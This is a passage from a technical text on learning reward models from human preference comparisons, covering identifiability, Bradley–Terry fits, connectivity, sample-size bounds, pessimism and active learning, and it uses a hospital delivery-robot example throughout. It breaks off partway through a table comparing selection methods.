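So far we have assumed that we know how people turn their goals into choices, and this assumption affects what the data can reveal. For example, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that rewards are easier to identify if people judge a segment by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones than if they add up its rewards. Without any such assumption, we can identify almost nothing about what a person wants.

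Suppose a porter takes the back corridor every morning although the lift is quicker. He may like the quiet, in which case a robot learning from him should also take the corridor. Or he may want to be quick but overestimate the queue for the lift, in which case it shouldn't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. They assume that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help. The observer's task is to split this behaviour into a reward and a planner.

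They prove that every reward fits the observed behaviour, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and outputs that behaviour. They also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a robot adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, since a planner that ignores its reward looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They then construct three degenerate explanations, which for the porter would be:

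- He wants nothing, and simply behaves as he does.
- He wants only to do exactly what he does at each moment, and he succeeds.
- He hates doing exactly what he does at each moment, and he always picks the worst option.

Their argument that simplicity does not help runs as follows:

1. Every explanation that fits must generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
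2. Each degenerate explanation consists of that program and a few extra lines. All three are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. Any explanation has a mirror image in which the reward and the planner both change sign. A porter who skilfully pursues quiet becomes one who wants noise and skilfully avoids it. The mirror image is about as short as the original and recommends the opposite to the robot.
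4. A sensible explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it must specify each bias in detail.

Armstrong and Mindermann present the last step as a conjecture. They point out, for example, that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that a sensible account of people would have to include such facts. They also note that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple recipe.

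These points are weaker than the rest of the argument. If people really do act by pursuing goals imperfectly, a sensible explanation may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The main conclusion still holds, because even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, its mirror image and the degenerate explanations would be only slightly longer, so a preference for short programs would barely favour it. The argument depends on a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short, which seems a mild requirement. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

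People nevertheless work out what others want every day, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that do not come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet while playing poker against Bob. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call fits both explanations, but her reasoning would show which is true. In a later post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong adds that a short rule for inspecting an agent's program could pick out a reward far more complex than the rule itself, but nobody has such a rule for human brains.

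In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether modest assumptions are enough to infer what a person wants. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the true reward for some of the tasks. Their demonstrators were simulated agents in small mazes, many with a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. A neural network learned each agent's way of planning and its reward at the same time. To apply the near-optimality assumption, the researchers first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner. They then measured how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the learned reward.

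| What the method assumed about the demonstrator | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | 67% |
| Noisily rational | 80% |
| Close to optimal, with biases learned | 86% |
| Known rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, with biases learned | 90% |
| No assumption of near-optimality, with biases learned | less than 3% |

The method in the last row predicted the demonstrators' actions better than the one that started near optimal, but it learned almost nothing about what they wanted. For optimal demonstrators, its predictions in new mazes were 72% accurate, compared with 64% for the other method.

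The experiment only partly supports the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, because the simulated agents were built to satisfy the assumptions. People may plan differently in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. The neural network was also an imperfect planner. For optimal demonstrators, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and the network about 87%, so the flexible method lost more through approximation than it gained by learning biases. Every method in the previous section also makes a normative assumption, since the Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry models both assume that people choose better options more often. A later section covers what happens when such a model is misspecified.

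### What a Bradley–Terry fit converges to

There may also be no single score that can describe people's answers to comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the answers instead of assuming that a score exists. For each pair of options that people compare, unlimited data would reveal the probability that they prefer one to the other. A Bradley–Terry score can reproduce these probabilities if and only if each option can be given a positive strength such that the odds that people prefer A to B equal A's strength divided by B's. The score is the logarithm of the strength.

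This means the odds must multiply. If nurses prefer trip A to trip B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. No score can reproduce a cycle, in which they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that a score is guaranteed to exist if, for each prompt, the data collector draws the preferred and rejected responses independently, for instance from a good language model and a bad one. A response's score is then the logarithm of how much more likely it is among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. But a score like this describes how the two models differ, so it reflects what people want only as far as the choice of models does. The Bradley–Terry model may fit poorly if someone writes each preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two responses are then not independent.

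When no score fits exactly, the estimate still converges to the score whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. The result therefore depends on which pairs the data collector asks about. Suppose nurses prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every trip the same score. If nobody asks them to compare C and A, the best fit matches the other two preferences exactly but predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

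Pukdee and colleagues tested this convergence on artificial data. They built one set of preferences that a score could represent and another that it couldn't, with the same best-fitting score for both. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the best-fitting score in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the first set but was still 6.6 for the second.

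### Margin and connectivity

Even if a score fits perfectly, some datasets reveal it far more efficiently than others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that matter, one of which is the margin, the difference in true reward between two options. A fitted reward ranks a pair correctly as long as its error in the margin is smaller than the margin itself, so rough estimates are enough when margins are large. In an experiment with 16 artificial items, they spaced the scores evenly without changing the ranking. This substantially raised accuracy when there were few comparisons, and raised it most for the pairs whose scores had been closest.

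Connectivity measures how well the comparisons constrain the reward differences that matter in use. To calculate it, take two candidate rewards and find how much they disagree about the pairs that people compare. Divide this by how much they disagree about the options on which the reward will be used. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio for any two candidates. If it is close to zero, two rewards can agree on nearly every recorded question and still differ widely in use. The bound that Pukdee and colleagues prove on the squared error in reward differences is inversely proportional to connectivity. (How fast the error falls as comparisons accumulate is a matter for the next section.)

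Suppose the tray robot made two trips by day and two by night. Day nurses compare only the day trips, and night nurses compare only the night trips. The reward model gives each trip its own score. Adding 10 to both night scores, or subtracting 10, leaves every prediction the same, so we could not learn even from unlimited answers whether the staff prefer day or night deliveries. A regularised fit still produces one set of scores, because it centres each pair on zero, as if day and night trips were equally good on average. If night deliveries wake the patients, the scores will not reflect it, and a robot that can choose its own delivery times may well go at night, when the corridors are empty. Testing the model on more answers of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

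When each option has its own score, connectivity is the number of options times a standard measure of how well a network holds together, known as the Fiedler value. Here the trips are the points of the network and the comparisons are the links. For the four trips, we get:

| Which trips the nurses compare | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| Day with day and night with night only | 0 |
| As above, but one comparison in ten is between one particular day trip and one particular night trip | 0.36 |
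| As above, but one comparison in three is between those two trips | 0.78 |
| All six pairs equally often | 2.67 |

With unlimited answers, one link between the groups is enough to identify all the differences. For the same number of answers, more links make the error bound smaller.

A reward built from shared features can also connect the groups. If the score depends only on minutes saved and near-collisions, what the day nurses' answers reveal about the weights on those features also applies at night. But comparisons can't reveal the weight of a feature that never differs between the options being compared, so the answers of the nurse who only compared trips with equal times have a connectivity of zero in a linear model.

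In the artificial experiments, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough. Pukdee and colleagues then trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real preference datasets. They tested the models on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection, using labels from a strong existing reward model.

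| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two datasets that emphasise safety despite its smaller margins, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its higher connectivity. With only four datasets, the evidence is suggestive at best. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. Connectivity is still the more practical measure, because margins depend on the true reward, which nobody knows in advance, while connectivity depends on which pairs people compare and not on how they answer. A hospital could calculate connectivity before asking the nurses anything, and add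 comparisons between day and night trips to increase it.

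## How many comparisons does a reward model need?

Engineers have fitted reward models to as few as 12 comparisons and as many as 26 million, and no single number suits every task. Theory shows how quickly errors shrink as comparisons are added, but also that a policy can stay bad if the added comparisons are about the wrong things. In experiments on language models, what people compare and how carefully they do it often matter more than how many comparisons they make.

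### The square-root rule

The standard result is for linear rewards with *d* features. Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward has this form, that engineers already know the features, and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. The features and weights also have to stay within known limits. For *n* comparisons, they prove that the best-fitting reward satisfies

typical error ≤ C × √((*d* + log(1/δ)) / *n*)

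with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant. To calculate the typical error, take the error in the fitted reward difference for each recorded comparison, square these errors, average them and take the square root.

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. A reward with twice as many features needs about twice as many comparisons for the same error.

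The constant C in the bound also matters, because it grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Suppose a near-collision has a true penalty of 2, and a nurse compares trips that differ only by one near-collision. By the usual large-sample formula, the estimated penalty has a standard error of about 0.31 after 100 answers and 0.15 after 400. If the true penalty were 5, the same precision would take about 16 times as many answers, because she would almost always prefer the trip without the near-collision, and we learn little from answers we can predict.

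### Coverage

The typical error is an average over the recorded comparisons, so it can be small even when the error elsewhere is very large. Suppose only one comparison in 100 involves a wet floor. The standard error of the weight on wet floors is then ten times what it would be if every comparison involved one, and matching that lower error would take 100 times as many comparisons. The average can stay small because the larger error affects only one comparison in 100. For the feature differences that people do compare, no method can improve on the square-root rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

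Training favours the options that the reward model overestimates, so the robot may meet wet floors more often than the nurses did. That would make poor coverage of wet floors in the data more harmful.

Zhu and colleagues built an example in which this leads to a bad policy. We keep their rewards but move the example to the hospital. The tray robot can take a service tunnel or a corridor, and it can go fast or at normal speed. The true reward weights are −1 for the tunnel and 0.1 for going fast, so the best trip is a fast one along the corridor. Of the *n* comparisons, *n* − 1 are between fast and normal-speed trips through the tunnel, and one is between the tunnel and the corridor, both at normal speed.

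Under the Bradley–Terry model, the nurse has a 27% chance of preferring the tunnel in that one comparison. If she does, the best fit makes the tunnel's weight as large as the limits allow, because no other answer contradicts it. A greedy policy, which picks the trip with the highest fitted reward, then uses the tunnel and gets a true reward at least 1 lower than the best trip's. Increasing *n* doesn't help, because every additional comparison is about speed.

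Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least 0.1 for any *n* above 1, although one step of the proof assumes more than 500 comparisons. They multiply the chance of the wrong answer (more than 0.26) by the loss of 1, then by 0.5 to allow for bad luck in the other comparisons. The bound is cautious, since a direct calculation for the hospital version gives an average loss of about 0.27 when *n* is large.

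### The pessimistic estimator

Their remedy is to distrust options that the data say little about. It works as follows:

1. Fit the reward as usual.
2. Keep every reward that is close enough to the best fit, using the error bound to decide how close.
3. Choose a reference option, and give each policy the lowest advantage over the reference that any of these rewards allows.
4. Pick the policy with the highest of these low estimates.

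The table shows what happens when the nurse wrongly prefers the tunnel. We keep each weight between −2 and 2, use 95% intervals for the low estimates, and take a normal trip along the corridor as the reference. The nurse prefers the fast trip in 52.5% of the comparisons about speed, the rate the true reward predicts.

| Trip | True reward | Best fit | Low estimate, 1,001 comparisons | Low estimate, 10,001 comparisons |
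|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel, fast | −0.9 | 2.1 | −2.02 | −1.94 |
| Tunnel, normal | −1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Corridor, normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, fast | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

The greedy policy takes the fast trip through the tunnel. The pessimistic policy avoids the tunnel, because a single answer can't rule out that the tunnel is terrible. With 1,001 comparisons, the pessimistic policy takes a normal trip along the corridor and loses 0.1. With 10,001, it has enough evidence about speed to choose the best trip.

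The data cover fast corridor trips even though nobody compared one with anything. This is because a fast corridor trip differs from a normal one only in speed, and the data on tunnel trips show the value of speed.

For the pessimistic policy, Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a constant times √(*d*/*n*) times a coverage factor. This factor measures how far the best policy's features are from the reference's, relative to how much the recorded comparisons vary in that direction. In the example it is close to 1. If the tunnel were the best route, it would be about √*n*, which would cancel the benefit of more data. The comparisons therefore need to cover the best policy well, but not the bad options. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

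Pessimism leads to a worse choice when the rarely seen option is the better one. If the tunnel were safer and faster, the pessimistic robot would still keep to the corridor until someone collected more comparisons.

The choice of reference also matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the option that appears most often in the data, which here is a normal trip through the tunnel. Relative to that reference, the corridor is the uncertain choice, with a low estimate of −2. The pessimistic robot would therefore use the tunnel every time and lose about 1 per trip, which is worse than the greedy policy's average. A hospital would do better to choose a reference it already knows is acceptable.

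Zhu and colleagues simulated their example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. With more comparisons, the best-fitting reward became more accurate on the recorded comparisons, but the greedy policy stayed poor, while the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero. The pessimistic method is harder to apply to neural networks, because engineers can't easily search through all the rewards that fit the data. Instead, they often penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, where coverage is usually better. The paper's bound for nonlinear rewards also contains a term that does not shrink with more data, so the square-root rule is only a rough guide for large networks.

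### When a correct ranking is enough

The counterexample is contrived because the comparison that matters makes up a shrinking share of the data. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, study the same linear setting but keep each pair's share fixed as the dataset grows. They assume a finite number of situations and actions, a single best action in each situation, and comparisons that determine every feature difference between the available actions, directly or in combination. They prove that without the last condition, no method can be sure of eventually finding the best actions.

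Under these assumptions the average loss falls exponentially with *n*, far faster than 1/√*n*. Their algorithm estimates the reward difference between any two actions from a weighted combination of the recorded comparisons, with weights chosen to keep the variance low, and it does not need pessimism.

The faster rate is possible because a policy only has to rank the best action first. Suppose one trip has a reward 1 higher than another, so that nurses prefer it 73% of the time, and we choose the trip that the majority of their answers favour. The chance of choosing the wrong trip is 12% after 5 answers, 1.1% after 21 and 0.08% after 41. Going from 21 to 41 answers reduces the standard error of the estimated reward difference by only about 30%, but it makes a wrong choice about 14 times less likely.

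The exponential rate depends on the margin between the options. If the margin is 0.1 instead of 1, the majority of 41 answers is still wrong about 37% of the time. Chen and Tan show that their rate is essentially the best possible for a given set of differences. The square-root rule is still the right guide for someone who doesn't know in advance how close the best options are.

### One label for a whole trip

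In these results people compare single choices, such as two responses to a prompt. A nurse who judges whole trips gives one answer about many decisions, and the learner has to work out which decisions mattered. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how much harder this makes learning. They start with a fixed set of trajectories, each with a single noisy score for its total reward. Their algorithm fits a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the recorded scores, then uses those rewards to train a policy pessimistically.

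With *n* trajectories of *H* steps, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the loss is at most about *H*²√(*C*/*n*). The coverage factor *C* is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often the recorded behaviour does. The number of trajectories needed grows with the fourth power of their length, so trajectories twice as long require 16 times as many. Ren and Xie prove that no method can avoid this growth. When every step has its own label, the known minimum grows with the third power. The extra factor of *H* comes from combining all the steps into one score. Uncertainty about the environment or a large number of actions can't explain it, because their hardest case has no uncertainty about how the environment behaves and only two actions at each step.

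The same rate holds when people compare pairs of trajectories under the Bradley–Terry model, apart from constants that depend on the range of total rewards. These constants probably matter for long trips, whose total rewards can be far apart. People's answers are then predictable and less informative, as with the penalty of 5.

The proofs need several assumptions:

- The set of candidate rewards includes the true one.
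- The functions that estimate future reward are flexible enough to represent the values that the algorithm calculates.
- The recorded behaviour covers the best policy.
- The person judges a trip by the sum of its step rewards.

The last assumption is essential. Suppose each of a delivery's *H* steps has one right action out of two, the recorded robot chose at random, and the delivery succeeds only if every step is right. Only one trajectory in 2^*H* succeeds, and all the others are labelled "failed", however close they came. Ren and Xie prove that the data needed can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. For 20 steps, their bound implies that reducing the average loss below 1/8 can take more than 260,000 trajectories, even though the data cover every action well. The hospital could avoid this by asking nurses to judge individual legs of a trip.

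### Ratings or comparisons?

People can also rate each option with a number, and engineers must then choose whether to fit the ratings directly or fit the differences between them. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse this choice for datasets with several rated responses to each prompt. They assume each rating consists of a part the model can learn, an arbitrary offset shared by all responses to the prompt, and random noise.

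For example, a nurse might rate two trips 8 and 6 on a quiet day, and two similar trips 5 and 3 on a busy one. A model fitted to the ratings may attribute the 3-point drop to some feature of the later trips. A model fitted to the differences is unaffected, because the difference is 2 on both days. Lee and colleagues prove error bounds for both methods when engineers choose from a finite list of candidate rewards. A shift like this can add an error to the bound for fitting ratings that more data won't remove, but it adds none to the bound for fitting differences.

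For linear rewards, neither fitting the ratings directly nor fitting the differences between them is always better. Taking differences discards information about the overall level, and that information is useful if there is no offset and the responses to a prompt rarely differ in the ways that matter. In simulations with 200 situations and 8 rated actions in each, fitting the ratings directly worked better when there was no offset, and fitting differences worked better once the offset was large.

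Lee and colleagues also tested linear rewards on 800 prompts for a language model, using scores from existing reward models in place of human ratings. Fitting differences was clearly better once each prompt had at least 64 rated responses. With 512 per prompt, it reduced the loss from choosing the wrong response by 9.7% to 24%. But 64 responses for each of 800 prompts is 51,200 ratings, so the experiment gives little guidance for small datasets. The analysis treats prompts and responses separately because rating more responses to the same prompt may not show what people want for other prompts. The theory covers squared errors in rating differences, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley–Terry loss.

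### What more data has bought in practice

For language models, researchers usually measure accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is an early study that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. It fitted reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, to between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons added a little over three points. Doubling the size of the model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points. The full training set took thousands of hours to label, so at that scale using a larger model may well have been cheaper than collecting more comparisons.

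The gains are small partly because people disagree. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. A reward model can't predict one person's choices much better than other people can, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single human. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the model gets the size of a preference right, so the reward can keep improving after accuracy has levelled off.

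The figure of 1.1 points does not apply to other datasets. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. Doubling the data helped the larger models less. The average gain per doubling was highest for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at between 2.4% and 4.7%. They also cite work on the Llama 2 models in which accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million comparisons.

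These gains are for test comparisons from the same source as the training data. Shen and colleagues also used RewardBench, a public test of chat, reasoning and safety, where more data from the same source often failed to help and sometimes reduced accuracy. UltraFeedback was the best training set for chat at every size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. They report that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The two datasets were almost equally good in Pukdee and colleagues' experiment on connectivity, so this result doesn't show that SafeRLHF is better in general.

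They also found that training on pairs of very different responses often helped the smallest model more than training on randomly chosen pairs, but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

### Label noise

Shen and colleagues then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the training data. They conclude that performance was unaffected until they had swapped 30% to 40% of the labels, but some of their results were worse than that suggests. With 30% swapped, most models kept more than 90% of their best accuracy, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF kept only 79%. If its best accuracy was 70%, it would have fallen to 55%, hardly better than guessing.

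Random labelling mistakes do little harm when data are plentiful. If 88% of people prefer one response and we swap 30% of the labels at random, 65% of the labels still favour it. The model still ranks the responses correctly, but the fitted reward difference shrinks from 2 to about 0.6. When Shen and colleagues added noise to their labels, their models' predicted probabilities likewise moved towards 50%.

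Such mistakes do more harm in a small dataset. When two options are nearly equal, swapping 30% of the labels reduces the average signal in each answer to 40% of its former strength, so it takes about six times as many answers to compensate. This assumes the mistakes are random, unlike those of the nurses who judge every trip from the ward-door camera.

### Fewer labels, more carefully chosen

In the largest recent study, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and trained eight reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. Their 8-billion-parameter model beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks.

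The team checked the pairs in two stages. In the first, human annotators verified a small set. The team trained a reward model, found which of the human-verified pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with human-verified examples as a guide. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models checked the remaining pairs without further human work.

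To separate the effects of quantity and quality, Liu and colleagues ran tests on an early version of their dataset, which had 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. About 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the total, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

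Another test measured how much it helps when annotators check pairs carefully. They checked pairs under three sets of working conditions, and the team trained a separate reward model on the pairs from each.

| How annotators worked | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no additional checking | 71.0 |
| They saw only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| They also saw notes on the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 |
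| They also used search engines and language models to check facts and code | 74.2 |

In a separate comparison, checking by language models alone added only 0.1 points. Most of the gain therefore came from giving people the information and tools to judge well, while quick opinions on each pair added little.

These results support spending a limited budget on better labels, but they don't show that a small set of good labels is cheap to produce. The 290,000 pairs came from a search through millions, and even that set is about seven times the size of HelpSteer3, which is at the large end of small datasets.

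### Why no single number answers the question

With the large-sample formulas, we can compare the different demands on a dataset. The options in the table are nearly equal in reward, so an error of 0.1 in a reward difference would change a predicted probability from 50% to 52.5%. Every comparison is informative about the weights in question, except in the wet-floor example.

| Goal and conditions | Comparisons needed |
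|---|---|
| One weight, with a standard error of 0.1 | 400 |
| Two weights, with a typical error of 0.1 in reward differences | 800 |
| 4,096 weights, with the same typical error | 1.6 million |
| One weight, when only one comparison in 100 involves its feature (such as wet floors) | 40,000 |
| One weight, when 30% of labels are swapped at random and engineers correct for it | 2,500 |
| The better of two trips that differ by 1, with about a 1% risk of error | 21 |
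| The better of two trips that differ by 0.1, with the same risk | 2,200 |

The row with 4,096 weights corresponds to a mid-sized language model, yet engineers train useful reward models on tens of thousands of comparisons. The estimate of 1.6 million is too high for these models partly because their features are not equally important. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually vary in far fewer directions than there are features. Regularisation also limits the weights that the data barely constrain, and many uses need only a correct ranking.

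How a reward model will be used can affect the number of comparisons it needs as much as anything in the table. A model that picks the better of two ordinary responses only has to be right about responses like those in its data. If the model is used to train a policy, it may also have to judge responses unlike any in its data, because the policy may produce them. Later sections cover a game-playing agent that needed about 100 comparisons and language-model experiments in which about 2,000 were the minimum for a useful reward model.

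Engineers can use the data they have to estimate how much collecting more would help. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a preference dataset report how much accuracy improves when a reward model is trained on all of it rather than on 10% to 25% of it. The hospital could do the same with its nurses' answers, as long as it tests the reward model on the kinds of trips the trained robot will make. If accuracy improves only slightly on those trips, the next hundred answers should be about situations the nurses have rarely judged.

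## How can a small dataset be made to go further?

Engineers can make a small dataset go further by choosing which comparisons people label, learning features from unlabelled recordings, and adding other kinds of evidence. Good features seem to help most reliably. Choosing comparisons can eliminate most of the labelling or none of it, depending on the dataset. Added evidence helps only to the extent that the assumption linking it to what people want is correct.

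### Choosing which comparisons to label

If a reward model uses only two features, a hospital can see that its nurses have rarely judged wet floors, but nobody can list the gaps in the data for a neural network that takes camera images as input. In active learning, an algorithm instead uses the answers so far to choose the next comparison to ask about.

Most earlier methods needed the agent to perform new behaviour for people to judge, in a simulator or in the real world. Shin and colleagues adapted active learning to offline datasets by replaying what the agent had already done:

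1. Cut the recorded trajectories into segments and draw random pairs of them.
2. Ask a person to label a few random pairs, and train an ensemble of reward models on the answers.
3. For each remaining pair, let every member of the ensemble predict the person's choice, and score how much the members disagree.
4. Replay the pair with the highest score, record the answer, and train the ensemble again.
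5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget for labels runs out.
6. Use the learned reward to score every step in the whole record, and train a policy on the scored record without any new practice.

The disagreement score is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of members that prefer the first segment. It is zero when they all agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly.

Suppose the nurse's first two answers show that a near-collision is as bad as a delay of two to five minutes. The five reward models in an ensemble fitted to these answers give estimates of 2.2, 2.8, 3.4, 4.0 and 4.6 minutes. Each candidate question compares a safe trip with a faster one that has a near-collision.

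| Extra minutes saved by the faster trip | Members that prefer the faster trip | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1 of 5 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The algorithm selects the question about the three-minute difference because the questions at the top and bottom of the table would not narrow the range. If the nurse answers consistently, the range shrinks from three minutes to one or two.

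The disagreement score counts the members' votes but ignores how confident each member is. Information gain takes confidence into account. It is the uncertainty of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual members, measured in bits. Suppose three members give the first segment a 52% chance of being preferred and two give it 48%. The disagreement score is 0.24, but the expected gain is only 0.001 bits because every prediction is close to 50%. If three members give 95% and two give 5%, the disagreement score is still 0.24, but the expected gain is 0.69 bits because the answer will show that some members are badly wrong.

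### What the chosen comparisons achieved

On many standard offline benchmarks, a constant reward works about as well as the true one (discussed in a later section), so Shin and colleagues focused on five tasks where the reward matters. The table gives the final policy's score, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100.

| Task | Random comparisons | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen by information gain |
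|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 |
| Simulated running robot | 96 | 114 | 101 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 159 |

The experiments used very few labels. In the small maze, five random comparisons and ten chosen ones gave a policy close to one trained on the true reward for a million recorded steps. The running robot, which has 17 measurements per observation compared with the maze's four, started with 50 random comparisons and received ten more per round.

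Shin and colleagues write that choosing questions by disagreement beat random choice on all five tasks, but their traffic result contradicts this. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and raw scores on the kitchen task never went above about 0.5, so small differences look large there. The answers also came from the true reward rather than from people, who get tired and change their minds. When the team replaced the ensemble with dropout, which imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of a single network, choosing by disagreement did worse than random choice on four of the five tasks. The algorithm can only select good questions if its uncertainty estimate is good.

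More strikingly, the policies learned behaviour that the record did not contain. One dataset consisted of an agent moving between random points in an open maze. One of the researchers compared segments from it, preferring those that went anticlockwise, and the trained policy circled the maze indefinitely, although no recorded trajectory completed a circle. In another test, the record came from a controller that randomly moved a cart with a pole hinged to it. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps in the record, and 111 under the trained policy. Offline training can join pieces of different trajectories, so the record needs to contain the pieces of a behaviour but not the whole behaviour.

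Six volunteers also taught the circling behaviour successfully. Each answered 100 random questions, and the algorithm then chose from those. The study therefore shows that the method works with human answers, but not that it saved the volunteers any effort.

### What theory promises

The usual mathematical approach is to ask people about whichever comparison has the widest error bar. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels when the aim is to predict which option people prefer. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3, give or take 2, for one pair and 0.2, give or take 0.8, for another. The first pair has the wider error bar, but its whole range is above zero, so the preferred option is already clear. The second pair's range includes zero, so the preference could go either way.

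The practical method therefore scores each pair by the half-width of its error bar minus the size of its estimated difference. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the algorithm queries the second.

Zhao and Jun prove how many labels this can save in a simple case. Each of *d* pairs tests a different weight, and the reward difference is 1 for all but one pair, where it is a small number ε. The widest-error-bar method cycles through every pair until it has settled the hardest one, which takes about *d*/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's method drops each easy pair once it is clear and needs about *d* + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Choosing pairs at random would also spread the labels evenly, so it would need about as many as the widest-error-bar method.

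The theory assumes a linear reward with known features, people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and no exact ties. If two trips are equally good, the method will keep using labels on that pair until the budget runs out. The method's usefulness also depends on what the reward is for, because about half of the 200 labels in the example go to one near-tie, and a robot that gets a near-tie wrong loses very little.

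Zhao and Jun also tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between chatbot responses. They trained a linear reward on fixed features from a small language model, requesting labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, their method predicted held-out choices better than random selection and four other rules. In a second test, the trained rewards picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. Their method again did better than all five alternatives, although some differences were within the margin of error.

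### When random choice does as well

Results from language models are less encouraging. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of choosing which two responses to label for each prompt in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 open models generate responses to about 60,000 prompts, and a large language model judged them in place of people. They used each resulting dataset to fine-tune a language model directly with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gains from some of these selection methods, in percentage points over the starting model.

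| How the rule picks two responses | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain on a reward-model test |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The pair with the most uncertain preference | 1.6 | 29.7 |
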